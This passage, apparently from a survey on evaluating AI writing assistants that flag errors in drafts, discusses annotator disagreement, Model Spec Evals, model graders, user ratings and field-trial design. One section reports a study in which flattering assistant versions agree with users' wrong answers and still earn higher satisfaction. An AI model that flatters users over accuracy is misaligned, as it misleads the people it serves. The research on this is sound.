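### What disagreement shows

The participants in PITCH all chose the same best point for only 30% of the messages, although 77% of the messages had at least one point that everyone accepted. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because people kept their original choice 85% of the time when they reviewed it after seeing the others' choices.

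Some messages fitted in more than one place. One suggestion about snacks worked when the group first mentioned food and again when the subject came up much later. Averaging the two positions would have put it in the middle of a discussion about something else. PITCH therefore counts a match with any participant. This is lenient, because a message can please one person and annoy two others. Wang and colleagues also report the share of the group that would have accepted each choice, which averaged 34.5% for models deciding live, compared with 76.1% when the rest of the group judged a participant's own choices.

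The example email would divide people in a similar way. Suppose all ten editors would mention the wrong total when asked to shorten the email, but only four would mention the remark about Martin. Under a majority vote, the correct answer is to stay silent about Martin, and a model that mentions the remark gets the same penalty as one that comments on a good sentence. If the test keeps the individual votes, mentioning the remark agrees with four editors and silence agrees with six, so neither choice gains or loses much, while silence about the total agrees with none.

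The votes can also serve as rough probabilities, as in the training recipe. If the four who would speak mostly train junior staff, that may be a reason to add a setting for new employees. Pei and colleagues had only one annotator judge each response, so their data can't show any of this.

### Model Spec Evals

Model Spec Evals, which Guo and Wolfe released in March 2026, has 596 prompts covering 225 "focus areas", each based on an important clause of OpenAI's Model Spec. Every prompt is a short conversation with a note on what counts as compliance. In one prompt, a company has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the model should write just one even though the user asks for three.

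GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and the note, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. To check the notes, the researchers wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and looked into any disagreement with the grader. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so its score may be inflated because it followed its own reading of the rules. OpenAI has since released newer models.

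These prompts can show whether a model respects the order of authority that an embedded assistant depends on. The haiku example is close to a "Shorten" button with instructions to return only the new text, so a model that obeys won't mention the wrong total. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the manager would hear about the error.

The test has fewer than three prompts per focus area on average. If a model failed all three prompts about overstepping, its total would fall by only half a percentage point. Three prompts are also too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%. Guo and Wolfe describe the test as a low-resolution view and warn that its scores aren't weighted by importance or by how people use the models. The test covers simple, everyday text conversations, without drafts that grow over time, attachments or side panels.

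The rules a grader applies can be read in more than one way. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set principles against each other, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities. A grader that gives the same score five times may just be choosing the same one of two conflicting clauses each time.

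### Model graders and user ratings

A model can grade thousands of replies cheaply, and does so well when the question is narrow. In *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 checked whether a predicted reason for wanting help matched the reason the person had given, and it agreed with the majority of five people in 95.8% of 48 cases. Whether help is valuable is harder to judge. For *ATOD* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed a model's grades of unrequested help. The researcher agreed with 95.3% of the grades for whether the help was grounded in the conversation, but only 81.6% of the grades for whether it was beneficial. People sometimes disagree with each other on such questions too. The grader in *MSI-Bench* agreed with people 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other.

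Graders can also miss the faults that the test is about. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers planted a different error in each of seven copies of a project. The unchanged copy scored 95%, and only made-up data lowered the score substantially. A headline that gave the wrong main finding did not.

Matched drafts avoid much of this problem because the developer already knows the answer, so the grader doesn't have to find the wrong total. It only has to check whether the reply says that the items add up to £10,250 and whether the text still gives the original prices. People should decide whether the comment was worth making and whether a busy reader would notice it.

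Asking users to rate each reply can be misleading because they tend to mark down an assistant that disagrees with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions to a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement. On a benchmark where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with the ordinary version, the accurate one or one of two flattering versions, they rated their satisfaction with the accurate version 3.76 out of 5 and with the ordinary one 4.41. They also found the accurate version less respectful.

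In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. A model graded the final emails, and their quality didn't differ significantly between versions. Naveed and Fain point out that they measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, and that people may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its disagreement.

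Immediate ratings share a weakness with acceptance data, because users can't rate a warning they never received. If the assistant shortens the email well but ignores the wrong total, the manager will probably give it five stars before finding out about the £2,000 the following week.

### Measuring what happens after sending

Field tests can wait until next week. The most reliable kind is a randomised rollout, in which chance decides who gets the feature, as in Twitter's experiment. Randomising by writer is better than randomising by email, because someone who sees a flag on one email may check their own sums in the next. If colleagues edit each other's drafts, everyone on a team should get the same version.

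Serious errors are rare, so the groups have to be large. If 5 emails in 1,000 go out with a serious fault and the assistant cuts that to 2.5, a company would need about 9,400 emails in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if a few careless writers make most of the mistakes. The company can make the comparison more sensitive by running the detector in both groups, showing the flags in only one, and comparing only the flagged emails. Hiding the flags means knowingly letting some wrong prices go out, which is hard to defend once the company has good evidence that the flags work. The question about a possible suicide note shouldn't be part of such an experiment.

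Later regret is a useful measure for problems without a right answer. A week after sending, the software could show the manager the sentence about Martin and ask, "Would you have wanted a warning about this?" It should ask both people who saw a flag and people who didn't, and include some sentences the detector didn't flag. The answers will depend partly on luck, since the manager may regret the remark only if Priya objected to it.

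The company can count factual errors that come to light after an email is sent. Signs include a second email that begins "Sorry, the correct total is", an invoice that doesn't match the quote, or a report of leaked personal data. The assistant's own detector shouldn't do the counting, because it would miss the same errors it missed before sending. Recorded corrections are incomplete, since a client who was undercharged may never mention it, so people who don't know which group an email came from could also check a random sample of sent messages, with the writers' permission.

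A planted-error study is a cheaper step between the laboratory and a rollout. In the user study for *Jarvis* (2026), an assistant that joins group calls, one participant deliberately made false statements about a research paper during the sessions. A judge then labelled each of the assistant's interruptions for timing, accuracy, necessity and how people reacted. Researchers could adapt this for email by giving volunteers a price list and a half-written quote with a wrong total, asking them to finish and shorten the quote, and recording what they send.

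Whatever the measure, the trial should last for months and include a small group that never gets the flags. Writers may read every flag in the first two weeks because the feature is new, and a short trial would end before they stop.
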